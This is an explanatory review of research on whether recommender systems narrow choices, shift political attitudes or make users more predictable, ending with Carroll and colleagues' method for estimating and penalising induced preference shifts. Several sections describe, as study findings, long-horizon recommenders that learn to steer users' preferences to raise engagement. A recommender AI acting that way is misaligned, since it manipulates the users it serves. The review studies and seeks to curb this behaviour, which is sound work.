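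In an invented example, a system can show a user topic A or topic B. It considers only the next click, so it always shows the topic the user is more likely to click. Ana clicks on A 52% of the time and on B 48% of the time, and Ben has the reverse preference. Each recommendation moves the user's interests 1% of the remaining way towards the topic shown. After 100 recommendations, Ana clicks on A and Ben clicks on B about 82% of the time. Their interests were almost the same at the start and are now far apart. Each is also easier to predict, because the variance of their clicks on their favourite topic has fallen from 0.25 to about 0.14.

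Occasional variety limits this. If the system shows the less likely topic one time in ten, Ana's interest in A settles at about 90% on average instead of approaching 100%. Lankireddy and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a contextual bandit, an algorithm that chooses items using information about the user. Their bandit wrongly assumes that the user's tastes are fixed, and it can polarise users when it explores less and mostly repeats what has worked. Under certain conditions, it still learns what the population prefers.

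Lankireddy and colleagues also describe two related models. In the first, by Rossi and colleagues (2021), a news recommender with less randomness is more effective but polarises opinions more. In the second, by Kalimeris and colleagues (2021), engagement rises while the diversity of preferences falls. All of these results support reallyeli's by-product explanation, but they depend on the assumption that exposure draws people towards what they see.

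### Narrowing without a recommender

People may also narrow their choices on their own. In *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019) modelled users who don't know how much they will enjoy an item until they try it, and who then judge similar items by that experience. For example, someone who enjoys a film will expect to enjoy its sequel.

In the worked example, there are four items in a ring, and the user initially expects each to be worth 0. If the user tries item 0 and finds that it is worth 0.5, the expected value of its two neighbours rises to 0.25 and that of the item opposite to only 0.125, so the user stays nearby. If item 0 turns out to be worth −0.5, the neighbours have a lower expected value than the item opposite, and a user who cares only about expected value moves away. But the user is also less uncertain about the neighbours, with a variance of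 0.75 against about 0.94 for the item opposite, so a sufficiently risk-averse user stays near an item they disliked.

Aridor and colleagues then simulated users who each try 20 of 200 items. Some users got no recommendations. Others had a recommender that combined how much people in general value each item with the user's own beliefs. A third group had an oracle with perfect information about what each user would enjoy. When similar items had similar values, users without recommendations chose items closer and closer together. Users with the recommender explored more widely, though less widely than users with the oracle. The recommender also made users more alike than in either of the other cases, because it gave everyone the same information about what is generally good.

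This is consistent with Chaney and colleagues' result. In both models, users of an ordinary recommender are more alike than they would be with perfect recommendations. Aridor and colleagues also model people with no recommender, and find that each person's choices are broader with one. Whether a recommender narrows behaviour therefore depends on what people would do without it, and researchers can't learn that from the logs of a platform that always recommends.

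Narrow consumption is not necessarily bad for users either. In simulations by Aridor and colleagues, users with no recommender and no risk aversion were better off when their choices were less diverse. They had found something they liked and stayed near it, while users with more varied choices had often moved on after a disappointment.

In *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024) argue that earlier work confused variety within a person's consumption with variety between people. They place each item on a line according to its genre. Variety between people is the variance of users' average positions, and variety within a person is the variance of each user's choices, averaged over users. They measure the filter bubble effect by dividing variety between people by variety within a person.

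Suppose that one user consumes items at positions 2 and 4, and another at 6 and 8. The variance between their averages is 4 and the variance within each user's consumption is 1, so the ratio is 4. If both switch to items at 4 and 6, the ratio falls to 0, although neither consumes a wider range than before. Simulations by Anwar and colleagues showed a similar pattern. Recommenders that relied on past consumption weakened the filter bubble effect by drawing everyone towards the same blockbusters, but had little effect on the variety of each person's choices. Recommending the most consumed items within each genre instead significantly widened each person's range. These results suggest that ordinary recommenders would make people easier to predict from one another's behaviour, without making each person's own behaviour more regular.

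### Evidence from real users

Aridor and colleagues meant their model to explain the findings of a study of the film site MovieLens by Nguyen and colleagues (2014). Users' choices narrowed over time whether or not they followed the site's recommendations, but narrowed less among those who did. Sonoda, Toriumi and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis and Modeling of Behavioral Changes in a News Service*, object that the study did not look closely enough at how the two groups differed. Those who followed recommendations may have been more curious to begin with.

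Sonoda and colleagues measured narrowing at Nikkei, one of Japan's largest newspaper companies. They grouped articles into topics by whether largely the same people read them. They then took 1,037 people who had subscribed in May 2017 and read between 10 and 100 articles, and compared the entropy of the topics they read in 1–10 June and 6–15 July. The average fell from 0.718 to 0.619, or about 14%, in five weeks. The fall is very unlikely to be chance, but it is small in practical terms. It is roughly equivalent to going from 1.6 equally read topics to 1.5 if they used base-2 logarithms, or from 2.1 to 1.9 if they used natural logarithms. They don't state which they used.

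Nikkei had no recommender at the time, so this result isn't evidence against recommenders. Sonoda and colleagues suspect in one passage that ranking played a part, but they later say that the service had no recommendation system and that diversity probably falls even without one.

The study also had no control group, and all the readers were new subscribers, who may sample widely at first and then settle into a routine. Part of the fall in entropy could come from how it was measured. Recent articles are hard to assign to topics because they have had little time to gather readers, so Sonoda and colleagues avoided the last weeks of their data. But a person with only one classifiable article in a period automatically scores 0, and they don't report how many classifiable articles each person read in each period. Entropy rose for 355 of the 1,037 readers, and this group included more women and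 more people under 40 than an equally large group whose entropy fell.

Sonoda and colleagues simulated 45 days of news reading to estimate what a recommender would do. In the simulation, each article strengthens the reader's interest in its subjects, especially where that interest is already above average. The entropy of readers' interests started at 3.63 in every case and ended at the following levels.

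| How the site chose articles | Entropy after 45 days |
|---|---|
| Articles similar to those already read | 1.21 |
| No recommender, but a selection that favours the reader's interests | 1.50 |
| No recommender, with all 5,000 of the day's articles on offer | 2.54 |
| Articles read by similar users | 2.80 |

In the simulation by Sonoda and colleagues, readers' interests narrowed in every case, and whether a recommender made this worse depended on the algorithm. Recommending similar articles narrowed interests the most. Recommending what similar people had read narrowed them less than showing readers the whole day's output, because it brought in subjects they would not have picked. The sizes of these effects depend on the rule the researchers chose for strengthening interests, and the field data could confirm only their direction.

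Research on exposure to diverse content is also divided. Anwar and colleagues cite work by Flaxman and colleagues in which algorithms showed people more diverse news than they would have found on their own, and a study by Bakshy and colleagues in which Facebook's feed reduced exposure to opposing views.

### Users who manage the algorithm

The studies so far treat a click as a response to the item on the screen. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people also choose their clicks to influence what they will see later. They built a music player, recruited 750 participants and told half of them that they would receive personalised recommendations at the end. They told the other half only that the study would use their behaviour to learn about people's musical preferences.

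Participants first listened as they normally would. Before a second session, they each read one of three randomly assigned descriptions of how the algorithm learned. Those who read that it mainly used likes and dislikes clicked those buttons 1.9 times as often as those who read that it mainly used listening time. Participants who expected recommendations also behaved differently on almost every measure from those who did not. The description did not affect the actual recommendations, so the differences must come from what people believed about the algorithm.

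In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants said they act strategically on the platforms they use. Some said they ignore content they like because they don't want to see too much of it. Others browse in private mode or keep separate accounts for different moods.

Strategic behaviour by users makes narrowing harder to interpret. Someone with one account for study music and another for parties would look like two narrow, predictable listeners, although their tastes are broad. Someone who never clicks on a guilty pleasure leaves a history narrower than their real preferences. Users can also try to broaden a feed that has become too narrow, which the simulations of Chaney and colleagues don't allow. But strategic behaviour need not make people harder to predict, because someone who carefully likes every song of a certain kind gives the algorithm a clearer signal than someone who rarely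 likes anything. Cen and colleagues measured how people used the player but did not measure how predictable their choices became.

### A direct test

None of these studies separates the effect of a narrow feed from a change in the person. The experiment zdgroff proposed in the 2021 forum thread could, if researchers assigned people to the two groups at random. Random assignment would supply the control group that the Nikkei study lacked. Putting both groups in the same environment afterwards would remove the effect of the options on offer, which can homogenise behaviour by themselves, as simulations by Chaney and colleagues show.

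The platform's existing model wouldn't give a fair comparison, because it would have been trained on far more data from the group that had been using the recommender. The researchers would need to train a new model on the same number of choices from each group, all made in the common environment. That environment should offer a fixed range of items, since an adaptive feed would start narrowing both groups' choices again. Repeating the comparison some weeks later would show whether any difference lasts.

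As zdgroff acknowledged, the design doesn't separate a change in preferences from new information, such as the discovery of a channel. Testing both groups on unfamiliar items would only partly solve this problem, because people can learn from a recommender that they like a whole genre. Such learning could also produce the opposite of the result Russell expects. If recommenders help people explore, as in the model by Aridor and colleagues, the group that used one might make more varied choices and be harder to predict.

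zdgroff suspected that the experiment would find no effect, and thought that such a result would be interesting only with access to one of the algorithms Russell has in mind and the amount of data it normally has. The size of the experiment matters too. Suppose that a model predicts 50% of one group's choices correctly and 51% of the other's. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 39,000 choices from each group, or about 390 people making 100 choices each. They would need more if some people are much more predictable than others. For a difference of a tenth of a percentage point, they would need about 3.9 million choices from each group, which in practice means working with a platform.

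reallyeli's objection, that the experiment can't show why users changed, calls for a further group. One group could use a recommender that maximises immediate clicks, another a recommender trained on long-run engagement, and a third could see random items. If both recommenders made people more predictable by the same amount, the by-product explanation would be enough. If the long-run recommender had a larger effect, that would be the first sign in real users of the kind of planning that Kasirzadeh and Evans found in simulation.

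## Do recommenders change preferences and opinions?

Even if that experiment found that a recommender had made people more predictable, it would not show what had changed in them. Suppose someone who never played jazz now plays it every evening. The app may only have changed what they know is available, by showing them that a jazz station exists. It may have changed how much they expect to enjoy the station, by showing them a high predicted score. Or it may have changed their taste, if months of listening taught them to like music they used to dislike. A feed could also change a political attitude, such as a view on immigration or on a rival party.

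The broad definition of preference used in this debate covers all four, since each helps determine what a person chooses. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, define preference more narrowly, as any mental process, conscious or not, that produces a sense of liking or disliking. They think personalised systems clearly change behaviour but less clearly change preferences, though they note that people often come to like something after they start doing it.

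A recommender that maximises clicks gains from any of these changes. The planner that chose item B over item A scored higher because the user clicked more often afterwards, whatever the reason. But Russell's claim requires a lasting change in taste or attitude that makes people easier to predict, since he writes of changed preferences and names the resurgence of fascism as a consequence. A recommender that changes only what people know about an item or expect from it influences their choices, as a good librarian does, without changing their preferences.

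### Beliefs about films

Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, ran a six-month experiment with 1,006 users of MovieLens, the site in Nguyen and colleagues' study of narrowing. MovieLens recommends films but does not stream them. For each user, the researchers took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and split them, from highest to lowest, into groups of three. From each group they randomly assigned one film to a recommendation set, one to an exposure set and one to a control set. Only films from the recommendation set could appear among the site's "top picks". In regular surveys, users said how many stars they expected to give films from the recommendation and exposure sets, and how sure they were. A survey question brings a film to mind without recommending it, so the exposure set isolates the effect of awareness.

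Among the film groups the experiment used, people watched about 1.2% of control films, 1.4% of exposure films and 3.2% of recommended films. On these figures, awareness accounts for about a tenth of the effect. On a looser measure that counts any film the user newly rated, awareness accounts for nearly half, but some users may have seen those films long before and rated them only because the survey reminded them.

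The effect on beliefs was small. On average, recommending a film did not make users surer of their expectations or move those expectations towards the site's prediction. Users who had been very unsure did move towards it, by about 0.05 stars on a five-star scale. The true effect may be larger, because the researchers could measure a changed belief only if the user had not yet watched the film, and the users most persuaded by a recommendation were the most likely to have watched it. Recommendations also made users look for information, raising the chance that they opened a film's details page from 1.2% to 5.7%. A later version of the paper, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), concludes that information has a stronger influence than exposure, particularly on less experienced consumers.

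Users' tastes need not have changed, since they may only have learned which films they would probably enjoy. This learning can still produce a feedback loop, because watching a film made users surer about similar films, and people were more likely to watch films they felt sure about. A recommendation could therefore lead users to one film and then to others like it, much as users stayed near a good first choice in the ring of four items described earlier.

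### Ratings that follow the prediction

Displayed predictions have a clearer effect on the ratings people give to things they have already seen. Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, asked MovieLens users to rate films again while showing them predictions, some deliberately too high or too low. Users tended to rate towards the prediction, whether or not it was accurate. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, found the same effect in laboratory experiments where people watched a television programme and then rated it. The further the researchers moved the displayed rating, the further viewers' own ratings moved. The effect also depended on how reliable viewers thought the system was, so having a number in mind does not fully explain it.

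Psychologists call this anchoring, the influence of a number on a later judgement. Aridor and colleagues see no conflict between the weak average effect they found on beliefs and the 2003 result, because they asked about films people had not yet seen.

Anchoring lowers a recommender's measured error without the system learning anything about the user. Suppose a viewer would give a film 3 stars, but the system displays a prediction of 4 and the viewer then gives it 3.3. The error falls from 1 star to 0.7 because the prediction changed the rating. Of the experimental results on taste and belief, anchoring comes closest to showing that predictions make people more predictable. But a rating entered beside a suggested number is weak evidence of what someone likes. They may be unsure whether a film deserves 3 stars or 4 and use the suggestion as a guide to the scale, without becoming any more likely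 to choose a similar film next week.

### A lasting change that a company measured

Google has measured whether the ads on its search pages change how users click later. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Focusing on the Long-term*, studied whether users learn to ignore ads ("ads blindness") or to pay more attention to them ("ads sightedness"). They showed two groups of users different ads for a time, then showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in clicking must come from what users learned earlier.

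The change depended on the quality of the advertisements people had previously seen or clicked, measured by their relevance and the page they led to. Good advertisements made users more inclined to click on later ones, and poor advertisements made them less inclined. Hohnhold and colleagues used these results to predict long-run effects from short-run measurements. Google then gave quality more weight in its advertising auction and halved the number of advertisements it showed on mobile search pages.

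The design matches the experiment that zdgroff proposed, with all users in the same environment at the end, but it measures clicking, not predictability. It shows that a company can detect a lasting change in its users and choose its policies accordingly, which an outer loop requires. Here the incentive favoured fewer and better advertisements. The change is more likely to be in users' beliefs than in their tastes, since they had learned whether Google's advertisements were worth clicking.

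### Experiments on political attitudes

Several teams have run randomized experiments that changed people's feeds and then measured their political attitudes and behavior. Academics working with Meta ran two of these during the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the ranked one. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, kept the ranking but pushed down posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning.

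Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*) built a site that looked like YouTube and altered its recommendations. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*) paid people to use either X's ranked feed or its chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*) used a browser extension during the 2024 election campaign to move posts that expressed hostility to the other party, or anti-democratic views, up or down X users' feeds.

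| Experiment | People | Length | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues: chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram | More than 20,000 on each | 3 months | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues: a third less like-minded content on Facebook | 23,377 | 3 months | None detected |
| Liu and colleagues: slanted recommendations on a YouTube-like site | 8,883 in four studies | About 23 minutes | Mostly none; at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
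| Gauthier and colleagues: ranked feed switched on | 1,206 | 7 weeks | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on policy and news |
| Gauthier and colleagues: ranked feed switched off | 3,759 | 7 weeks | 0.02 standard deviations, not significant |
| Piccardi and colleagues: hostile posts moved up or down on X | 1,256 | 10 days | About 2 points on a 100-point scale of feeling towards the other party |

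An effect of 0.12 standard deviations is small. It would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile.

In the Facebook experiment, the share of posts from like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 36.2%. Nyhan and colleagues measured eight outcomes, including dislike of the other party, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any of the eight. People engaged at a higher rate with the like-minded posts they still saw. This suggests that their interest in such posts had not declined, although the posts they still saw after the demotion were probably the ones Facebook had ranked highest to begin with.

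Liu and colleagues ran four studies with real YouTube videos on gun control and the minimum wage. In three of them, participants watched a video and then chose the next from four recommendations. In the slanted version, three of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched, and in the balanced version two did. Participants given slanted recommendations watched more one-sided videos, by about as much as the change in the menu would produce by itself. Their opinions did not change detectably, except that in one study conservatives and some moderates became slightly more conservative. The survey could detect persuasion, because moderates given slanted recommendations ended slightly more conservative if they had started with a conservative video than if they had started with a liberal one. In the fourth study, participants watched a fixed sequence of videos, and sequences that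 grew more extreme had no more effect than sequences that didn't.

The experiment on X produced the clearest change of opinion from a platform's own algorithm. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked feed were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable (25.2% against 19.6%) and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. The ranked feed also raised their engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It did not detectably change which party they identified with or how much they disliked the other side.

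The participants therefore moved in one political direction without becoming more polarised. This fits better with an algorithm that favours conservative posts, as Gauthier and colleagues found X's did, than with one that pushes each user towards the nearest extreme. Republicans and independents accounted for the change, while Democrats' views hardly moved, but the sample was too small to test the difference between these groups reliably.

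### Why the results differ

On X, switching users from the chronological feed to the ranked feed changed their opinions, but switching users from the ranked feed to the chronological one did not. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed introduced users to conservative activists, and some users followed them. In participants' chronological feeds, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for those who had switched to the ranked feed than for those who had stayed on the chronological one. People who leave the ranked feed still follow these accounts, so they keep seeing their posts.

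Suppose a ranked feed shifts a person's opinions by 0.12 standard deviations in the first two months and then has no further effect. If a researcher recruits people after several years on that feed and switches it off for half of them, the two halves will not differ, even though the feed changed everybody. Guess and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind, so their null result is compatible with an earlier effect. Nyhan and colleagues raise the same possibility about their own experiment, which for ethical reasons reduced exposure to like-minded sources rather than increasing it. Increasing it might have polarised people more than reducing it depolarised them.

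The asymmetry on X could instead arise because people who choose the chronological feed react differently to the same posts. Before the experiment, 76% of participants were using the ranked feed, which is the default, and the rest had chosen the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on age, education and other recorded traits, and the asymmetry remained, but they acknowledge that they can't exclude differences in personality. To settle this, researchers would need to randomise the feed for new users before they choose one.

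The amount of politics in the feed also matters. Political posts made up 6.9% of what the median Facebook user saw in 2020, and news made up 6.7%. About half of the posts in the X feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected were political. Cutting posts from like-minded sources on Facebook by a third therefore mostly reduced the number of non-political posts, such as those about family or hobbies, that people saw from friends who shared their politics.

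Some attitudes move more easily than others. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the X researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues can shift within weeks, while deeper political identities may take much longer. Dislike of the other party changed in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, where the researchers selected posts for their hostility. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain says that interventions that only adjust ideological exposure often do little, while those that target animosity have a measurable effect.

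Results can also depend on when people are surveyed. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports that people felt worse about their political opponents just after reading posts chosen by Twitter's engagement-based ranking than just after reading posts from a chronological timeline. That feeling may be gone by the time of a survey weeks later.

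### What a null result can rule out

The null results count against the idea that ranked feeds quickly radicalise the average user. If a few weeks of slanted content changed most people's attitudes a lot, experiments with thousands of participants would have found it. They are much weaker evidence about slow changes. Nyhan and colleagues could reliably detect a change of about 0.02 standard deviations in dislike of the other party. Suppose the true effect were 0.015 every three months, just below that threshold. If it accumulated without fading, it would reach 0.6 after ten years, a large change. If half of the total faded every three months, it would level off at 0.03. A three-month experiment can't distinguish these cases. Nyhan and colleagues found no difference in effect between people who had joined Facebook recently and those who had joined long ago, which counts a little against a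 long accumulation, but they call for longer experiments and for experiments on new users.

A small group could also change a great deal without moving the average much. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their samples could miss a small, highly susceptible population. They add that they seem to be near the limit of how many people researchers can recruit for such time-consuming studies, so smaller effects may always be hard to detect in controlled experiments.

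Experiments that randomly assign individual users also miss the effects of changing the ranking across a whole platform. If ranking by engagement rewards angry posts, people may write more of them, and those posts reach the control group too. Comparing the groups would not reveal this effect, because both would have experienced it.

These results also don't settle whether a recommender could gain by changing its users. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's setting, a 0.25% rise in clicking was enough to make changing users worthwhile for a recommender that plans for the long run, and academic experiments on attitudes would miss an influence that small.

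### Are people with extreme views easier to predict?

Russell's account also depends on the premise that people with more extreme political views are more predictable in what they click. A search found no study that tested this directly by comparing prediction error for extreme and moderate users on the same items. Research on extremism and ranking mostly examines which content a ranking promotes. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), for example, uses simulations and experiments with hundreds of people to study rankings that change in response to what users do.

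The closest evidence comes from the choices that Liu and colleagues recorded. Liberals and conservatives, the outer thirds of their sample, picked videos from their own side only 4 to 5 percentage points more often than chance. When the menu was balanced, a guess that a participant would pick their own side would have been right about 55% of the time. The gain over chance may be small partly because viewers can't always tell a video's politics from its thumbnail. These results don't test Russell's premise, because the participants were not especially extreme and the comparison is with chance, not with moderates.

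The answer may also depend on the measure. In an invented example, two users each see equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing posts. The partisan clicks on 30% of posts from one side and 2% from the other, while the moderate clicks on 5% of both. The partisan is harder to predict post by post, since even a perfect model has an average squared error of about 0.11 on the partisan and 0.05 on the moderate. But if we know that a user clicked on a post and have to guess which side it came from, we will be right 94% of the time for the partisan and 50% for the moderate. Most people click on fewer than half of the posts they see, so anything that makes them click more often tends to raise the error on individual posts. A recommender that maximises clicks would still get more of them from the partisan, as in the earlier example of a feed filled with one party's posts.

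The experiments on attitudes recorded opinions, engagement, the accounts people followed and the posts they saw. None measured predictability, in the sense of how well a model could forecast a person's next action before and after the change. Platforms that took part in such experiments could calculate this from their logs, using the comparison of models described for zdgroff's experiment.

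## Estimating and penalising the preference shifts a recommender causes

The experiments on Facebook and X measured people's attitudes after a feed had already run for days or months. A company that wanted to avoid changing its users would need to estimate a new recommender's effects on them before releasing it. Carroll, Dragan, Russell and a colleague (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to calculate this estimate from a platform's logs, and then to penalise the recommender during training for the changes it would cause.

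### From choices to preferences

Carroll and colleagues represent a user's preferences at a given time as a list of numbers u, and each item as a list x of the same length. The item's value to the user is the product u·x, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A reader whose preferences for politics and sport are (0.9, 0.1) gets a value of 0.9 from an article purely about politics and 0.1 from one purely about sport. They measure engagement by this value instead of by clicks or watch time.

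A user's hidden state consists of their preferences and anything else that affects their later behaviour, such as what they expect the feed to show them. At each step the recommender shows a slate, or list of items, and the user chooses one item. The user's next hidden state depends on their current one and on the slate. The platform logs only the slates and the choices.

To infer preferences from choices, the method needs a rule that connects them. Carroll and colleagues use the conditional logit model, a standard tool in economics, in which a user chooses an item with probability proportional to e^(βu·x). The number β describes how consistently the user picks what they value most. Given the two articles, the reader above picks politics 69% of the time when β is 1 and 96% when β is 4.

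### Simulating a recommender before its release

Carroll and colleagues train a transformer on the logs. Given a user's slates and choices so far, it outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. Nobody can check that distribution directly, so the choice rule converts it into a prediction of the next choice, and training adjusts the network to make its predictions match what users chose. The network learns how preferences change from the data, whereas Krueger and colleagues, and Kasirzadeh and Evans, had to write rules for preference change into their simulations by hand.

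To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the method starts from a user's real history and infers their present preferences. The new recommender picks a slate, the network draws a likely choice from it, and the method adds both to the history and repeats. The forecast is the average of many such runs. The network has to make predictions for histories that no earlier recommender produced, so Carroll and colleagues hope that real logs will come from many different recommenders.

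Earlier recommenders may already have changed the preferences of the platform's existing users, and a forecast that starts from current preferences would include those changes in its baseline. Carroll and colleagues therefore train another network to estimate a user's initial preferences from their later behaviour, and a third to simulate how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender from the beginning.

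### Safe shifts and the penalty

Carroll and colleagues name some preference changes they are fairly willing to trust, which they call safe shifts, and treat any large departure from these as a reason to investigate. They don't try to define a harmful change. Their simplest baseline is the user's initial preferences, which makes any change suspect. They call this "very crude", since people's tastes change anyway.

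Carroll and colleagues' other baseline is natural preference shifts. Ideally, these would be the ways a person's preferences would change if they could see and consider everything available, without a recommender narrowing the choice. No data exist on such a person, so Carroll and colleagues approximate this with a recommender that picks at random. Even if one accepts random recommendations as a moral standard, the result depends on the catalogue. If 70% of a platform's videos are about sport, a random feed is about 70% sport, and the "natural" shifts are the ones that feed produces.

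They use the items a user chose to measure the distance between the preference shifts a recommender induces and the safe ones. For each chosen item, they subtract its value under the safe preferences from its value under the user's current preferences, then add up the differences over time. In their experiment, preferences and items are points on a circle, and an item's value is the cosine of the angle between the two. If a user's preferences move from 130° to 270° and the user then chooses an item at 270°, the item is worth 1 under the current preferences but would have been worth −0.77 under the initial ones. With the initial preferences as the safe ones, the distance for that step is 1.77.

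This distance does not measure how far preferences have moved. If the same user chose an item at 200°, halfway between the old and new preferences, the item would be worth 0.34 under both, and the distance would be zero despite a shift of 140°. The distance can also be negative, when the chosen item suits the earlier preferences better.

The penalised objective is engagement minus a weighted sum of the two distances. Let E be the value of the user's choices under their current preferences, I their value under the initial preferences, and N their value under the natural preferences, which are those that random recommendations would have produced. The objective is then E − ν₁(E − I) − ν₂(E − N), where ν₁ and ν₂ are the weights. Carroll and colleagues set both weights to ⅓, which simplifies the objective to (E + I + N)/3, so their penalised recommender gives equal weight to the user's current,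 initial and natural preferences.

### A simulation with the incentive built in

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, because they needed to know the true preferences to check the estimates. They had 10,000 histories of ten steps each and used 7,500 for training. Half came from a recommender that showed slates concentrated around random points on the circle, and half from one that showed an even mix of everything 80% of the time. The users' initial preferences clustered around 130°, with a standard deviation of 20°.

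These users drift towards convenient preferences, as in an economic theory by Bernheim and colleagues (2021). They expect future slates to contain more of whatever dominates the current one, and tend to adopt preferences that would make those slates more enjoyable. They also care about how much they would enjoy the slates with their existing preferences, which slows the drift.

The crucial assumption is that users near 270° choose far more consistently than users elsewhere. β, which sets how consistently users choose, has one peak of 1 at 80° and another of 4 at 270°. Under the choice rule, a user offered an even mix of everything gets an average value of about 0.45 from their choice if β is 1 and 0.86 if β is 4. The same feed therefore gets almost twice as much engagement from a user at 270° as from one at 80°, only because the user at 270° chooses less randomly.

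Carroll and colleagues did this deliberately, to create an incentive to make users more predictable. The simulation therefore builds in the third premise of Russell's argument, that some user states produce a better score than others. It can be used to test whether a recommender learns to act on that incentive and whether a penalty restrains it. It offers no evidence that real people become more engaged as they become more predictable, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that not all real settings will have this property.

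Predictability and engagement are also more closely linked in this simulation than on a real platform, because its users must choose something from every slate and so can't predictably ignore the feed.

### What the penalty changed

Carroll and colleagues trained recommenders by reinforcement learning, with a discount factor of 0.99 for the long-horizon systems and 0 for the myopic ones. In the main comparison, the recommenders trained on the simulated users themselves, and the researchers knew those users' exact preferences. The table shows total value per user, averaged over 1,000 simulated histories.

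| Value of the user's choices to | Myopic, no penalty | Long-horizon, no penalty | Myopic, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| All three combined | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon system earned 31% more engagement than the myopic one by driving users away from their initial preferences and concentrating them in one region of the circle. The items users ended up choosing were worthless on average under their initial preferences. The myopic system pushed users in the same direction but less strongly, as the by-product explanation predicts. Under random recommendations, users drifted the other way, towards 80°. The natural baseline therefore also moves, towards the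 nearer of the two places where users choose more consistently.

The penalty raised the long-horizon system's combined score from 6.33 to 16.05, but its engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Companies are unlikely to agree with Carroll and colleagues that this loss is slight. According to *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*, even a 0.02% gain in retention counts as highly significant at Kuaishou. Retention and simulated engagement are different quantities, but the 30% loss is more than a thousand times as large. The penalised system also got less engagement than the ordinary myopic system, so a company worried about manipulation could keep more engagement by not planning ahead.

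The penalised myopic system did better than the unpenalised one on every measure, including engagement, so the penalty involved no trade-off here. That may be an accident of the set-up, since Carroll and colleagues describe the behaviour of myopic systems as somewhat arbitrary.

The combined score is weak evidence that users were better off, because the penalised systems were trained to maximise it and should therefore beat systems trained on something else. Carroll and colleagues also plot users' preferences, which stay closer to the initial and natural ones under the penalised planner, but the penalty uses those same preferences as its baselines. A more independent test would use a measure that no system was trained on, such as how varied users' preferences remained.

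The table also shows that, besides reducing engagement, the penalty led the recommender to serve users' initial preferences better than their current ones. Under the penalised planner, users' choices were worth 6.21 when valued by their initial preferences and 5.28 when valued by their current ones. The distance from the initial preferences was therefore negative, which turned the penalty on it into a bonus.

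### Training on estimated users

A real company would not know its users' true preferences and usually would not have permission to test manipulative recommenders on them. Carroll and colleagues therefore repeated the training using only the network's simulated users, then tested the resulting systems on the true ones. The penalised planner scored 15.52 on the combined measure, almost as high as before, while the unpenalised planner scored 3.36. The penalty reduced engagement by about 14%, from 6.40 to 5.48.

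They also checked whether the network could judge recommenders without access to the true preferences.

| Long-horizon recommender | True combined score | Network's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty, trained on true users | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Penalised, trained on true users | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| No penalty, trained on estimated users | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Penalised, trained on estimated users | 15.52 | 15.15 |

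The network correctly rated each penalised system far above its unpenalised counterpart, though it reversed the order of the two penalised systems, whose scores were close. Its larger error was to overrate the worst system, which it scored at 7.17 when the true score was 3.36. Most of that error came from the natural baseline, the value of users' choices judged by their natural preferences, which the network estimated at 1.48 when the true figure was −1.83.

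Overestimating scores while still ranking recommenders correctly is the kind of error that matters most for safety, because a company that set a minimum acceptable score could approve a harmful system. Carroll and colleagues report that the network that simulates alternative histories is less accurate than the others, partly because it relies on estimated initial preferences and partly because it has to predict behaviour under a recommender missing from its training data.

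### The assumption about how people choose

The estimates depend on the choice rule that the researchers assume. Suppose a reader picks an article on politics over one on sport 73% of the time. If β is 1, the politics article is worth 1 more to the reader than the sport article, but if β is 2, it is worth only 0.5 more. If the reader later picks politics 88% of the time, the same choices could be explained by a doubling of the difference in value, which is a preference shift, or by a doubling of β, which means the reader has the same tastes but chooses more consistently.

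In the simulation, the gain from moving users comes from differences in β, and the method receives the true β for every point on the circle. When Carroll and colleagues gave it wrong values, both its estimates and its predictions of choices in held-out data became less accurate. A company can observe those choices, so it could compare several choice rules and keep the one that predicts best. This would not help it choose between rules that predict equally well but imply different preferences, as in the example of the reader. Carroll and colleagues mention that the penalty could instead be defined on behaviour alone. That would avoid assuming a choice rule, but it could no longer separate a change in preferences from a change in what the feed offers.

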